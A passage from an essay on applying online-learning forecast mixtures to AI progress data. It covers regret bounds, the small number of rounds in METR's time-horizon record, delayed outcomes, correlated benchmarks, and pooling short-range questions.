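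For practical purposes, the dependence on the pool reconciles the theorems. Regret measures how much worse a forecaster does than the best method in the pool, and that method may be terrible. Both trend lines through the FrontierMath Tier 4 scores, for example, were so far below the actual result that every weighting of them misses by at least 23 points. A forecaster who put all the weight on the log-odds line, the closer of the two, would still have had no regret. Shalizi and colleagues give the same warning about pools set up under different conditions. They add that promising low loss on future data that may change in any way would amount to solving the problem of induction. So the forecaster still needs an inductive bias, which now comes from the choice of pool, much as Sterkenburg and Grünwald place it in the list of candidate rules.

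### Too few rounds

METR's record allows only about six separate one-year forecasts, and even seven rounds would leave the basic guarantee for five methods at 0.34 a round. Errors in time-horizon forecasts have no upper limit, so a forecaster has to assume one to apply the guarantee. If forecasts and outcomes never differ by more than four doublings, a loss of 0.34 is about 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6. Most reasonable methods differ from each other by less than that.

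With so few rounds, the weights also hardly move. If a forecaster starts with 25% on each of the four earlier forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 and sets η for seven rounds, METR's figure of 719 minutes moves the weights to between 22% and 28%. If the forecaster uses the 431 minutes from private tasks instead, the weights end up between 24% and 27%, and a different method has the highest weight. Careful reweighting is therefore close to equal weighting early on. A much higher η would move the weights faster, but mostly in response to noise.

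Late outcomes make this worse. A forecaster who predicts one year ahead every quarter makes 28 forecasts in seven years, but at any moment three or four are unresolved. One safe approach is to run four separate mixtures, one for each quarter of the year, so that each mixture's last outcome is known before its next forecast. Each mixture then has only seven rounds, so the guarantee stays at 0.34 instead of falling to 0.17. With ten-year forecasts, the weights can't be adjusted until ten years after the first forecast.

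The guarantee doesn't assume independence, so it still holds when series are correlated, but counting each series as a separate round overstates the number of rounds. Suppose a strong new model sets records on 40 benchmarks in one month, and one method gave each of those results a probability 20% higher than its rival did. Updating on the 40 results separately multiplies the odds in that method's favour by 1.2^40, or about 1,500. If the results all reflect a single event, the right factor is closer to 1.2. Averaging the losses from each date and updating once per date is the more cautious approach.

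When a benchmark is close to its ceiling, scores stop moving and the last-value method becomes almost impossible to beat, so its weight rises just as the benchmark stops being useful. If the forecaster carries those weights over to a harder replacement, where scores start near zero and may climb fast, the mixture will start out predicting little change. Fixed Share would eventually correct this, but it would have to adapt to one more change in which method is best. The forecaster would lose less accuracy by returning to equal weights whenever a new measure begins, or by keeping separate weights for scores near the ceiling and scores far from it.

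### Pooling short questions

The obvious way to get more rounds is to ask about more things and use questions that resolve sooner, such as whether the best score on each of 50 benchmarks will rise by 5 points this quarter. Questions that resolve sooner help directly because the forecaster learns the answers before making the next forecasts. Switching from yearly to weekly questions increases the number of rounds from 1 to 52 a year.

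More series help only if luck on one question is partly independent of luck on the others. In the worst case, 50 questions that resolve on the same day count as one round, because all 50 could turn out alike. With full independence, 50 questions a quarter would supply in about a year the 196 outcomes needed to detect a small difference between two methods. AI benchmarks will fall well short of full independence, but a mix of benchmark scores, prices, revenues and incident counts would probably come closer.

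Using one set of weights for a wider mix of questions requires the same methods to forecast all of them well. The guarantee covers total loss over the pooled questions, so the weights can produce a low total while doing badly on the questions that matter. If S-curves are best on benchmark scores and count regression is best on incidents, the weights will favor the method that is best on the more common kind of question. Keeping separate weights for three kinds of series avoids this but triples the limit on total regret, from 0.80 to 2.4 for five methods under squared error. Some methods can't forecast some series at all. Robinson and Herbster describe "specialists", forecasters that skip some rounds, and a rule that allows this would let an S-curve with a fixed ceiling skip the time horizons.

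The largest assumption is that weights learned from short-range questions also suit long-range ones. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a quarter of a doubling in a month, which is well within the error of METR's measurements. The last-value method could therefore do about as well as other methods on monthly questions for years, yet a forecast it made three years ahead would be nine doublings too low. Weights from short-range questions are a reasonable guide to forecasting next quarter's best score on the Epoch index, but they could be badly misleading for forecasts about 2029.
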